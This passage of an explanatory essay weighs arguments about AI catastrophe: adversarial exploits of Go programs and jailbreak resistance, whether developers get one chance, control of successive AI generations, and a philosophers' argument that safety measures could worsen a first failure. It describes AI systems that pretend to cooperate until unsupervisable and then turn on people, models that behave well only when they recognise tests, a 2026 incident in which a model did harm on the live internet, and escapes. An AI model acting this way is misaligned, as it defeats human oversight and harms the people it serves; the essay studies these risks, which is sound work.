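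These results suggest that skill does not remove every weakness. Go should be an easy case to defend, because it has exact rules, few legal moves and no conflict between playing well and resisting attacks. A chatbot has to handle every possible text and remain useful to harmless users. The results also agree with the finding that capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well language models resisted jailbreaks.

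The attackers did have a great advantage, because they could practice without limit against an opponent that never learned from its defeats. Unless a company has published its model's weights, it can look for signs of such practice, ban the accounts involved and change the model. The experiments also concern errors that an opponent provokes on purpose, so they are no evidence that a skilled AI will develop dangerous aims.

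Today's failures also offer some hope to people who would have to stop a hostile AI. Yampolskiy says defenders must protect an infinite surface while an attacker needs only one weakness, but people could be the attackers. One Go program was stronger than human players, yet people who knew its weakness could beat it. But they learned of the weakness from another program that had practised against a frozen copy of the first, and a hostile AI might not let anyone practise against it.

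### Is there only one chance?

Yampolskiy's argument depends most on the claim that people will get only one chance. People would get no second chance after extinction, but engineers would face the danger unprepared only if no smaller failure with the same cause had happened first.

Suppose, as an illustration, that each smaller failure gives developers a 50 per cent chance of finding and removing its cause. After five failures with the same cause, the chance that it is still there is about 3 per cent. Without smaller failures, developers would not have had these opportunities to remove it. Optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about how many warnings there will be and how much people will learn from them.

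Belrose and Pope expect people to keep up with AI by using each generation of controllable AI to help control the next. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Ryan Greenblatt accepts this if each generation can make sure that the next is really on people's side. But he worries that developers might only manage to contain each generation well enough to get useful work out of it. He imagines that every AI smarter than humans only pretends to cooperate. Containment would then seem to work at every stage until people gave an AI tasks too hard for them to supervise, and it turned on them.

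Marks gives a reason such a problem might appear suddenly. Training cannot reward a model for tricking its raters until the model is able to trick them. Similarly, a model cannot start to pursue clicks on the "thumbs up" button, instead of the user's happiness, until it has learned that the button exists. Earlier models could pass the same tests honestly, and their good results would then be weak evidence about later models.

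Belrose replies that developers can run many controlled experiments, including on AIs that keep learning while in use. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* objects that experiments will not reveal every problem in advance, because a sufficiently clever AI would not mistake a simulation for a real opportunity to take over. *quick takes on ai is easy to control* accepts that researchers can probably work out what happens inside AIs and eventually learn to align them, but raises a concern about the order of events, because this research is slow.

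OpenAI acknowledged the same problem in a 2023 statement quoted by MIRI. It said that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, and that its existing alignment methods would therefore not work for a superintelligence.

The events of 2026 support both sides. The break-ins were limited failures that came before any catastrophe, and the developers responded with better isolation and monitoring, which is how gradual correction should work. But people can learn from a small failure only if they notice it, and OpenAI had missed warning signs for weeks.

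Claude Mythos 5 did harm after mistaking the real internet for a simulation, which showed that a model's beliefs about its surroundings can affect what it does. A model that was good at recognising tests could behave well only during them. The Go experiments suggest that correction can also fail, because nine rounds of it did not remove the underlying weakness. Gradual deployment therefore protects best against failures that show up early and have a cause people can find, and much less against an AI that hides its aims until it is powerful.

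### Can safety work make things worse?

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reach the strange conclusion that if a serious failure is certain, delaying it could make it worse. They describe a rock climber who is sure to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident.

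Applied to AI, their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. The philosophers define "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The premise that failure is certain is therefore less extreme than it sounds, but no jailbreak or agent incident described so far comes close to meeting that definition.

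Cappelen and colleagues doubt that failure can be avoided by improving safety faster than the danger grows. They argue that safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and that getting close to perfect safety takes ever greater precision, while doing harm does not. Even if AI strengthens attack and defence equally, attack will sometimes get ahead by chance.

The argument can hold even if it is uncertain whether a later failure will happen. Suppose that without a safety measure an early failure would kill 20,000 people, while with it a later failure might kill a million. The measure reduces expected deaths only if the chance of the later failure is below 2 per cent. If the later failure would kill 40,000, the chance need only be below 50 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on how much more damage later failures would do, which nobody knows.

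Another reply is to reduce the harm from a failure instead of trying to prevent it, like hanging a net below a climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that nets fail too, and that undoing harm is often harder than causing it. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because the climber would fall less often and could grab one on the way down. Some real safety measures also help in both ways. Keeping a model off the live internet, for example, makes an escape less likely and limits what the model can do if it misbehaves.

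Another objection is that minimising the size of the first disaster is the wrong goal. The philosophers consider a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If nothing could save the town or the city, it would be absurd not to save the village, even though saving it would make the first attack 15 times as deadly. The philosophers accept this, but reply that AI may be different because an early disaster might prompt people to prevent a later one.

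With this reply, their argument depends on people learning from failure. A fall from four feet helps the climber only if she then gives up or climbs more safely. If developers carried on as before after an accident that killed 10,000 people, the world would suffer both the early disaster and the later one. And if people can learn from failures, they can try to learn from tests and near misses before thousands die. Cappelen and colleagues say their reasoning applies again to every new climb, but that assumes nothing learned on one climb prevents the next fall.

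Even someone who was sure that the climber would fall could do better by persuading her to come down than by refusing her the chalk. The philosophers mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. Yampolskiy draws the same conclusion about superintelligence, saying on the Lex Fridman Podcast, "The only way to win this game is not to play it."

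Their most practical warning is that an AI that seems safe will attract more money, which could speed up the development of a dangerous one. This is a reason to be wary of fixes that hide a fault without removing its cause, such as a filter that blocks one published jailbreak but clears the way for a more powerful model. It is a much weaker objection to safety work that delays such a model until its developer has better evidence. OpenAI said in November 2026 that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases.
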